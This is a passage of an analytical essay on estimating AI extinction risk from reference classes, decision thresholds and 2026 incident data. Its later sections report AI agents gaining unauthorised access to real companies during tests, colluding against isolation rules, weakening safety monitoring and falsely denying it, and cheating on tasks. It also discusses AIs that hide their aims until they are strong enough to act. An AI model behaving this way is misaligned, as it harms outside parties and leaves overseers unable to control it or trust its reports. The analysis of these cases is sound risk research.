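A simple formula shows what is at stake in the choice between the two main classes. Let *w* be the weight that someone puts on the species class, leaving 1 − *w* for the technology class. If the rate of extinction is *s* in the first and *t* in the second, the combined estimate is

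*P* = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*t*.

With Alexander's two counts, *s* is 1 and *t* is 0, so *P* equals *w*. A person who says 10% and a person who says 90% can therefore agree about the history of both species and inventions. They disagree only about how closely AI resembles a successor species, so counting more past cases won't settle their disagreement.

With Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures, the same formula behaves very differently.

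| Weight on the species class (*w*) | Alexander's counts | Freitas-Groff, arithmetic means | Freitas-Groff, geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

Moving almost all the weight from technologies to species now changes the estimate by only about two percentage points, and under the geometric means it lowers the estimate. People disagree sharply about which class fits largely because they attach extreme rates to the classes. Once they replace 0% and 100% with more careful figures, how they count within the species class matters more than which class they choose, since estimates within that class run from 0% to 67%.

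No choice of *w* in the last two columns gets anyone close to 50%, so anyone who puts the risk that high must have other reasons. Getting there from 6.69% takes evidence that is about 14 times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. Starting from 0.524%, the evidence must be about 190 times as likely. Freitas-Groff recommends adjusting estimates this way, by asking what ratio of odds an argument supports. Optimists who put the risk at one in a million also need strong reasons, since both starting figures are thousands of times higher than theirs.

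A weakness of the formula is that it treats AI as belonging to one class or the other, though a superhuman AI would be both an invention and a newly capable agent. No past case was both, so we have no frequency for the combination, and *w* has to stand in for an argument about which resemblance matters more.

### "AI is different"

In 2026 a critic of arguments for AI risk complained that pessimists can reject any reference class by saying that AI is different. Whatever precedent an optimist brings up, the pessimist can imagine a future system powerful enough to break the comparison, such as a superintelligence that gets around the obstacles earlier technologies ran into. Nobody has specified this system in detail, so pessimists can suppose it differs from past cases in whatever way they need, and the limits of today's AI never count against it. The critic thinks this is why people who share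 the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

The critic also doubts that anyone can reason reliably about something so new. Scholars with full archives still disagree about how much the internet contributed to economic output and what ended slavery. If we struggle to explain past events, we should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented one from first principles.

One commenter agreed that past technologies are a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but considered them a poor guide to whether AI will automate all human mental work. Electricity, television and the telephone did not do so, the commenter argued, but nobody could have described how they would. There is a fairly clear mechanism by which AI could, which makes the record of those earlier technologies less persuasive.

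A reader made a similar argument in the discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay claiming that a 15% chance of doom is a different kind of number from the chance that a bridge will collapse. The reader imagined a planet that no meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They know enough physics to predict the impact, so it would be foolish for them to be reassured by the lack of past impacts.

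The essay's author agreed about the meteor but denied that AI is comparable. The inhabitants have watched other objects move and fall, and nobody disputes the mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism for AI. One person expects an AI to hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, and another expects institutions to keep AI safe. Both theories may predict exactly what we see today, and if they do, today's evidence can't favour either.

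The commenters are right that a known mechanism can justify leaving a reference class, however long its record, but the critic is right that merely asserting one isn't enough. Someone who says that AI is different should be able to say how it differs, why that would change the outcome, and what we would expect to observe if the claim were false. Optimists have to meet the same standard, because "Neanderthals didn't design *Homo sapiens*" is also a claim that AI is different. It can be used to dismiss the pessimists' precedent just as easily as "a plough has no goals" can be used to dismiss the optimists'.

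### Which features should decide

As with a single analogy, the features that matter are the ones that helped produce the outcome. Three come up repeatedly in the dispute: agency (pursuing goals), generality (being capable across many kinds of task), and deliberate design.

Agency is the best reason for not classing AI with other inventions. Looms and nuclear bombs don't pursue goals. Something that does can try again after a failure and respond to attempts to stop it, which is why Freitas-Groff expects comparisons with accidental threats to understate the danger from AI. But this applies only to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so an optimist who expects AI to remain a tool has a reason to keep classing it with other inventions.

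The breadth of the reference class affects the base rate more than one might expect. In a passage that Freitas-Groff cites, Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence alone doesn't give one species control over another. Freitas-Groff allows for this by averaging the damage humans have done across a class that includes other intelligent species, which have caused no extinctions as far as he knows.

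| Species that count as "newly capable" | Average share of large-animal species lost after one arrives |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The eight great ape species, including humans | 6.25% |
| About 450 primate species | 0.11% |

The extinctions are the same in every row. If AI only has to be more intelligent than its predecessors to belong in the class, the last two rows apply, and the precedent is mild. If it has to be general in the way that humans are, with language, planning and technology that accumulates, only the first row applies. The rate is then alarming, because half of the large animals died out. But a single species was responsible, so we can't tell how much another such newcomer would differ from us.

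AI is deliberately designed, which favours the optimists. Humans did not evolve to suit mammoths, but developers want AI to suit people and can change it when it doesn't. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason his species estimates might be too high for AI. How much lower they should be depends on how well developers can control what they make, which is one of the things pessimists doubt.

Past extinctions suggest that it might also matter how long the two parties have had to adapt to each other. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that Africa lost few of its large animals compared with other continents, apparently because they had evolved alongside humans. On this view, AI that improves gradually is less dangerous than AI that appears suddenly. But the African animals had a very long time to adapt. People can adapt faster than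 those animals could, through laws and institutions, though AI is also changing faster than early humans did.

Standing armies come closer to combining these features than either of the main classes does. People create them on purpose, they pursue goals, and they could overpower the governments that pay for them. Some have done so but many have not, and one could study what kept the loyal ones loyal. Their main weakness as a guide to AI is that soldiers are people, with families in the country they would be seizing, and even a successful coup leaves humans in charge.

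## How much must be shown before acting

People may have to vote on an AI law without knowing which past cases AI belongs with. How sure they need to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Hospitals observe many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse than wasting a bed. Criminal courts require strong evidence to convict, and so acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

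Pessimists tend to treat AI as a hospital treats chest pain, where a possible danger is reason to act before it is confirmed. *Simple argument that AI poses danger* argues that AI will probably change life on this planet faster than anything since our species appeared, and that nobody can precisely steer such a change while powerful groups want different things. The change could therefore go very badly for people. The author thinks this argument should be enough to justify acting, and finds talk about exact probabilities distracting at best.

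Optimists often sound more like the court. In the podcast shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, calls this sort of dispute "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes there is no risk until somebody demonstrates it and the other assumes there is danger until somebody demonstrates safety.

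Pessimists and optimists can each say that the other side is imposing something. A company that builds a dangerous AI exposes everybody to the danger, and a government that stops the company takes away its freedom and the benefits everybody would have had. So appealing to the burden of proof doesn't settle much until someone compares the danger with those losses.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

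In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), Cowen compares AI to printing and fire. He says nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of what it would change. It made possible the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps the Wars of Religion. Early critics of fire could have warned that it would kill people. Cowen thinks we would still choose both printing and fire if we were redoing history. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He also distrusts long arguments for doom. He argues that people who speculate for long enough become gloomy because it is easier to describe how a society falls apart than how it holds together.

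In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies that uncertainty doesn't make an outcome safe. He reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine, and then considers three better readings. The first is that things that kill everyone have a low base rate, which he answers with the example of the successor species. The second is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander returns to his approaching alien starship, whose crew might be scientists, missionaries, traders looking for uranium, or colonists on their way to Venus. By that reasoning, a hundred such stories would put the chance that the aliens kill us at 1%, and anyone could halve it by inventing a hundred more. The third is that a danger counts as zero until it is proven. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who said there was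 no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

The objection to counting stories is a good one, because extinction could happen in many ways, and many unlikely stories can add up to a likely result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* makes this point. Mowshowitz would apply Cowen's agnosticism to almost any other technology. But he thinks that once the intelligence that shapes the world is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, whichever story comes true. That claim needs its own defence, but agnosticism about the details doesn't refute it.

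The examples of printing and fire don't help Cowen much either. They show that people can be right to go ahead without knowing what will follow. To show that people who do this are usually right, he would have to count the other cases too, and he would then be using a base rate.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a fault similar to the one he finds in Cowen. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Applied to the starship, this rule would give traders, missionaries and killers 50% each, which can't all be right. The rule may work for a meaningless sentence such as his "bloxors are greeblic", but for anything else the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

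Cowen called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that it ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway, and left out competition with China, the difficulty of making AI safer before seeing more of it, and Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where nobody can state the odds. Cowen's original post had denied that an "ongoing stasis" was available. Since upheaval was coming with or without AI, he thought people should at least get something in return, such as cheap intelligence and help with other existential risks.

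On this fairer reading, Cowen is claiming that a halt would fail and that attempting one would lose us much of what AI could offer. That could be true even if the risk were as high as Alexander's 33%, and Alexander doesn't answer it in his post. However, the claim fits poorly with radical agnosticism. Cowen predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation won't happen, but he also says that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of such technologies. Even if stasis is impossible, people may be able to choose a slower or safer kind of change.

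### Can policy rest on these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case against acting on forecasts of extinction. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts. But they argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

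An inductive estimate of AI risk relies on counting similar past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none are similar enough. A deductive estimate calculates the probability from a model of how the world works. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds after working out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Physics allows a similar kind of calculation for asteroids. For AI, researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system needs by assuming that it needs as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption tenuous, and the estimate wouldn't show whether people will lose control of the system.

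The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it so close to zero that a graph doesn't show the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

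The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Garfinkel says that someone first hearing of a new danger might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If study usually lowers such estimates, a danger that nobody can study will stay at 10% for that reason alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor look less hard for reasons the estimates might be too low. They defend this by saying that only people with high estimates are asking governments to restrict anything, so the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

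A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty also counts against their own position. They say restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but this is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also thought good policies should help whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that calling a risk "negligible" is already a forecast, only a less clear one. Hickman thinks numbers are useful even without a good reference class. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Unlike forecasters of extinction, they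 got news daily and soon learned whether they had been right.

Using numbers also lets other people find mistakes, including one of Hickman's. Hickman imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid at 1%. After such an attack happens, the person raises the risk to one in a thousand. But if there was a 1% chance of raising it that far, the first estimate should have been at least one in 100,000. Someone who had said only that the risk was "negligible" could have made the same mistake without anybody noticing.

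Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept the same approach since. Their 2025 essay still gives no probability of extinction, and the measures they urged in 2026 would be useful across a wide range of risks.

### The action threshold

A little algebra shows how much probability a precaution needs. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *f*)*pL*. The precaution therefore pays if *C* is less than *fpL*, or

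*p* > *C*/(*fL*).

If a precaution costs 0.5% of what the catastrophe would cost and halves the risk, the threshold is 0.005/0.5, or 1%. All the figures in this table are invented to show how widely the threshold can vary.

| Precaution | Cost as a share of the loss (*C*/*L*) | Share of the risk removed (*f*) | Pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring with a small effect | 0.001% | 5% | 0.02% |
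| A moderate restriction that works | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| The same restriction when rivals ignore it | 0.5% | 2% | 25% |
| A very expensive halt that works | 10% | 50% | 20% |

A possibility proof shows only that *p* is above zero, not that it is above any of these thresholds. A low base rate can rule out one measure and still justify another. If the record of past inventions puts the risk at 0.5%, the moderate restriction isn't worth its cost, but the monitoring is worth 25 times its cost. In the tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Both estimates would justify the monitoring, but only the AI expert's is above the 1% threshold for the restriction.

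Cowen's best arguments concern *f* and *C*. If China continues developing AI regardless, a restriction removes little of the risk, and if AI would bring great benefits, a restriction sacrifices a lot. Two people can therefore agree about *p* and still disagree about whether to restrict AI. If restrictions would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, *f* is negative and no value of *p* could justify restrictions.

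Knightian uncertainty is harder to fit into the formula, because someone who accepts it refuses to assign *p* a value. But the formula requires only a judgment about whether *p* is above the threshold. A government that weighs costs this way and rejects the moderate restriction is acting as if *p* were below 1%, whether or not it says so.

It could instead follow Narayanan and Kapoor and adopt only precautions that bring a net benefit even when the risk is small. At a risk of 0.1%, only the monitoring does. But if the risk is 10%, the restriction brings a net benefit of 4.5% of *L*, compared with about 0.5% for the monitoring. The cautious rule then gives up almost nine-tenths of the benefit, which is what worried the reader who wanted policies that also help when the risk is high.

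The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks a small probability is enough to justify the less burdensome precautions. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving calls for urgent research and precautions. That 1% is the chance of developing the technology, not the chance of extinction. If the technology had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, *p* would be 0.1%, which is enough to justify the monitoring in the table but not the restriction.

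A commenter called fergusq objected that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that whoever makes them bears the burden of proof. David Mathers answered that superhuman AI is not an extraordinary prospect when some of the world's most innovative companies are trying to build it. Mathers assumed a 25% chance that it would arrive within a century, spread this evenly over ten decades, and divided the next decade's share by five, which still left 0.5%. But fergusq also argued that researchers can't usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that many people are already trying, so more effort would achieve little. In the formula, this means *f* is close to zero. The objection would hold even if the chance were 1%, so a better estimate of *p* would not answer it.

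### Pascal's mugging

The mere possibility of harm justifies acting only if *L* is unlimited. The threshold *C*/(*fL*) then falls to zero, and any precaution that removes some of the risk is worth taking for any finite *C*. The mathematician Blaise Pascal used this reasoning to argue for believing in God, claiming that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss.

Philosophers use a story called Pascal's mugging to illustrate the trouble with unlimited stakes. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people. Even if you put the chance that he can at one in a billion, the expected loss is a thousand lives, which are worth more than a wallet. If you still hesitate, he can name a larger number. But a second stranger could make the same threat to stop you from handing the wallet over, and the calculation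 would then not help you decide. Arguments about AI that rely on unlimited stakes have the same problem, because somebody can always suggest that an AI we failed to build would have prevented some other unlimited loss.

Chappell is inclined to answer Pascal's mugger by treating astronomical stakes as a sign that the claim's probability is proportionately negligible. If the mugger multiplies the stakes he claims by a thousand, you divide your credence by a thousand, and the expected loss stays the same. Chappell finds the stakes of preventing human extinction much more credible than the mugger's.

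Narayanan and Kapoor see Pascal's reasoning in the claim that extinction would be unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future lives. But they acknowledge that the numbers are alarming even without those lives. A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Neither figure depends on unlimited stakes, so a pessimist who believes the 1% estimate isn't relying on Pascal's reasoning, though the estimate itself still needs a basis.

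### Losses that end the game

Alexander's other reason for caution is that some losses are permanent. He agrees that technology has been a great bet. Inventions such as petrol and medicines sometimes cause harm, but society survives the failures and comes out far ahead on average. That average doesn't help if there is one loss society can't recover from. His readers at Astral Codex Ten quote him as saying that "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great."

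Suppose a casino triples your stake if a fair coin lands heads and keeps it if the coin lands tails. On average, each bet returns one and a half times what you staked. If you bet everything ten times in a row, your average result is about 58 times your starting money, but all of that comes from the one chance in 1,024 that every toss is heads, and a single tails loses everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow fastest over many bets, you would stake only a quarter of your money each time. Five heads and five tails would then leave you with 1.8 times what you started with.

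Several readers objected that the rule assumes each doubling of your money is equally valuable. Somebody who values every extra dollar equally *should* bet everything. Under the Kelly attitude, losing everything is infinitely bad, so taken literally the rule forbids even a one in a billion risk of ruin, and Pascal's problem returns. Alexander's argument is better as a reason for a large but finite *L*, because in an extinction we would also lose everything that later inventions could have given us. We would still need to ask whether *p* is above the threshold.

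Another reader thought that the Kelly criterion supports AI research because research consists of many separate bets, such as the chess program Stockfish and ChatGPT. On this view, a gambler whose bets keep paying off should raise the stakes. This is sensible as long as no single bet can lose everything. But if a capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win against humans, a series of successes would not show when the next bet could lose everything.

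Someone else replied that refusing a technology altogether is the real 100% bet. Unlike extinction, a refusal is something a society can reverse the next year, but that would be too late for people who die in the meantime.

### When waiting also costs lives

Bostrom's earlier work helped to make pessimism about AI respectable, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

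His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This is the break-even point for average lifespan, not a recommendation to accept that risk. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

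The choice is usually between launching AI now and launching it later, so waiting is a precaution like any other. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of the eight billion that extinction would cause. This assumes that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths at once, which favors launching early. If a year of safety work halved the risk of extinction, the delay would save more lives than it lost at any risk above about 1.6%. If each year of work removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, the threshold would be about 7.8%. Starting from a risk of 10%, people should then wait three years, while the risk falls to 9%, 8.1% and 7.3%, and launch because it is now below the threshold.

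Bostrom's more detailed models lead to similar conclusions. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, the best delay is usually less than ten years. A long wait adds little if safety improves very quickly, because a short wait is enough, or very slowly, because the risk barely falls. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. For many of the models' settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

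These results count only people alive now. If extinction would also prevent ten lives for every one it ended, *L* would be eleven times as large, and the 1.6% threshold would fall to about 0.14%. Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays can be best for humanity, including future generations, if they make extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

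The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also tolerate a different level of risk from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Safety research might then fail to make anyone safer, because a developer with a safer system could launch it sooner.

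## Single incidents and measured rates in today's AI systems

Neanderthals and ploughs would matter less to this dispute if people could learn what they need from AI itself. That was the point of the comparison with the war in Ukraine in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*: direct evidence about a case should displace broad comparisons. Such evidence has already overturned one of the author's own expectations about AI. In 2015 the author thought it very likely that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would have goals that were easy to observe, because intelligence and goals go together in animals. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of pursuing anything. (That evidence has dated too, since companies now build language models into agents that work towards a goal through many steps.)

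A friend asked the author for a better analogy than evolution, and the author had none. Someone who learns that rockets in space don't move like objects in air may ask what they do move like. The author thinks the right answer is "nothing", and that the person has to learn how rockets work.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar demand of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they say has many parables but little data. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, the company they run, which works on training AI to do people's jobs, so they have a commercial interest in AI development continuing. Their main evidence is that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in its training and often with new tools, yet rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They add that models became much easier to control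 between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing models, noticing problems and fixing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a friendly answer weak evidence of friendly aims, because developers train a model until it gives friendly answers. Barnett and colleagues object that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies, since they might be poisoned. But we trust the coworker partly because of a base rate with a long history, in which countless people have shared food without poisoning anyone. The record for AI is much shorter, and all of it comes from models that could not have taken over the world.

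S.K., who answered the essay line by line online, also argues that no existing model could defeat humanity or keep running without people, so a model with the goal of taking over would gain nothing by trying now. It might also detect when people were testing it. A safe model and a patient, dangerous one would then both behave well today.

On this view, today's systems are themselves only an analogy for much more capable ones. In Bartha's terms, today's AI is the source and the future AI is the target. Casualty figures from Ukraine come from the war they are used to describe, but using an experiment on a 2026 model to predict a superintelligence is more like forecasting the next war from the last one. The difference that worries pessimists most is that the future AI could win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the gap between before and after, and argue that people can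 test safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it "on the first try".

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They compare intermediate AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. If AIs spend long enough at that stage, people can watch them fail and correct them, and each forecast only has to cover a slightly more capable system. This is a good answer if abilities grow gradually and dangerous AIs reveal that they are dangerous early on, which S.K.'s patient AI would not do. Even so, if developers keep using similar methods, today's models resemble future AI much more closely than Neanderthals or looms do.

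### What the incidents of 2026 refute

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model's task was to break into a fictional target. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

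Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and, according to TechSpot, accepted blame for a "failure of operational security". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three cases were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison. Anthropic most wanted to see a model recognise that a target was real and stop by itself, but it saw this only in the most recent of the three.

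These cases refute the claims that a model told to attack a make-believe target will always stop when the target turns out to be real, and that testing an AI can never hurt people outside the test. The models were pursuing the task they had been given, so a pessimist who cites these cases as evidence of an AI turning against its makers is claiming too much.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to a Fortune report that month. In the best-known case, agents taking a cybersecurity test in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been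 communicating when OpenAI meant them to be isolated, and that 700 of those took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

One of Hanania's eight reasons for optimism was that AIs will keep one another in check. The Hugging Face case shows that they don't always do so. It is weaker evidence against Hanania's own version of the claim, which was only a probability, and agents from different companies might still restrain one another.

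On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the explanation, agents can interfere with their monitoring without being told to, and developers can't always find out what an agent did by asking it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has measured how models respond when asked about their own attempts to cheat in tests. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

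In November 2025, before any of this became public, Barnett and colleagues argued that the most plausible future risks are those with "direct precedents in existing AI systems". Their examples were flattery and reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). By their standard, the list should now include break-ins that nobody wanted and large groups of agents working together against the rules of a test.

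### Cases without a clear denominator

Calculating an incident rate requires choosing what to divide the incidents by. Anthropic found three incidents in its first review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. According to TechSpot, those incidents involved six runs. After finding a fourth incident that the first review had missed, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

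In a separate case, AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Where people looked | Cases found | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
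| Anthropic's wide search | 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts | about 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | about 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |

The share in the last row is about 5,000 times the share in the middle row. Both counts could be right, because many of the 481 million transcripts came from work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, while in all 43 of AISI's runs one model had a reason to attack something and a way to reach the real world. The last row is therefore much more relevant to a company that uses Claude to test network security than to one that uses it to summarise contracts. People who argue about which past cases AI belongs with face the same problem, but here they can rerun the test under the conditions they care about.

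*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Nobody knows how many uses of AI the reports came from, so they can't show whether such behaviour is common. They do give some idea of how serious the reported cases are. The site's classifier, a language model, rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe.

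### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests avoid part of this problem because the tester decides how many runs there are. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives 20 models a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

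*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios from 11 environments, in which Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

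With 25 scenarios and five repeats, each model gets at least 125 runs. One cheating run in 125 would already be 0.8%, so unless Gray Swan used many more runs, the best score depends on very few cases. The uncertainty is therefore large. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Luck may explain part of a gap like the one between 0.8% and 4.1%, but it can't explain the gap between either score and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

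AISI has run a similar test with 475 runs for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, among others. AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task and that the model used as a shortcut to the goal. Its tasks and definition differ from Gray Swan's and it tested older models, so the lower scores in December don't show that models improved. The headline would be true even if each model had cheated only once in 475 runs, so it doesn't tell readers how often the models cheated.

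### From a rate to an incident

If an agent cheats with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.8% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

| Model | Rate per run | At least one case in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
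| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A low rate therefore doesn't rule out incidents, and a company that runs the best-behaved model a thousand times should expect some. One incident also reveals little about the rate. Suppose someone hears only that an agent cheated at least once in 100 runs. This was almost certain if the agent was Gemini 3.8 Flash and 55% likely if it was GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is less than twice as likely with Gemini, although Gemini's cheating rate is almost 80 times as high. In a thousand runs, at least one such incident is almost certain with either model, so hearing of one wouldn't help to tell them apart. The full count would, even for 100 runs, since one should expect about 63 cases from Gemini and about one from GPT.

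The same arithmetic gives some support to the optimists' argument from ordinary use. If ten million conversations with AI had contained no plots against humanity, the rate of such plots would very likely be below about three in ten million, assuming that somebody would have noticed them. That is a strong result for ordinary conversations, but a rate of one in ten million would still mean about a hundred plots in a billion conversations.

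The 55% is right only for a user whose mix of tasks is similar to Gray Swan's, because the rate of cheating can vary between tasks. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A user whose tasks all resembled that scenario would almost certainly see cheating within 100 runs, while a user who never set such a task would see none.

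Runs also aren't always independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely cheated alone. Rejecting the cheat didn't stop the others from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for agents in a team.

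Dependence also changes how incidents are distributed. If 100 agents each have a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of seeing any cheating is 55% when they act independently. It falls to 0.8% when they all always do the same thing, but then any cheating produces 100 cases at once. The average number of cases is the same either way. A manager worried about small losses can ignore the difference, but it should matter to someone worried about catastrophe, because 700 agents attacking the same company can do things that 700 separate cheats could not.

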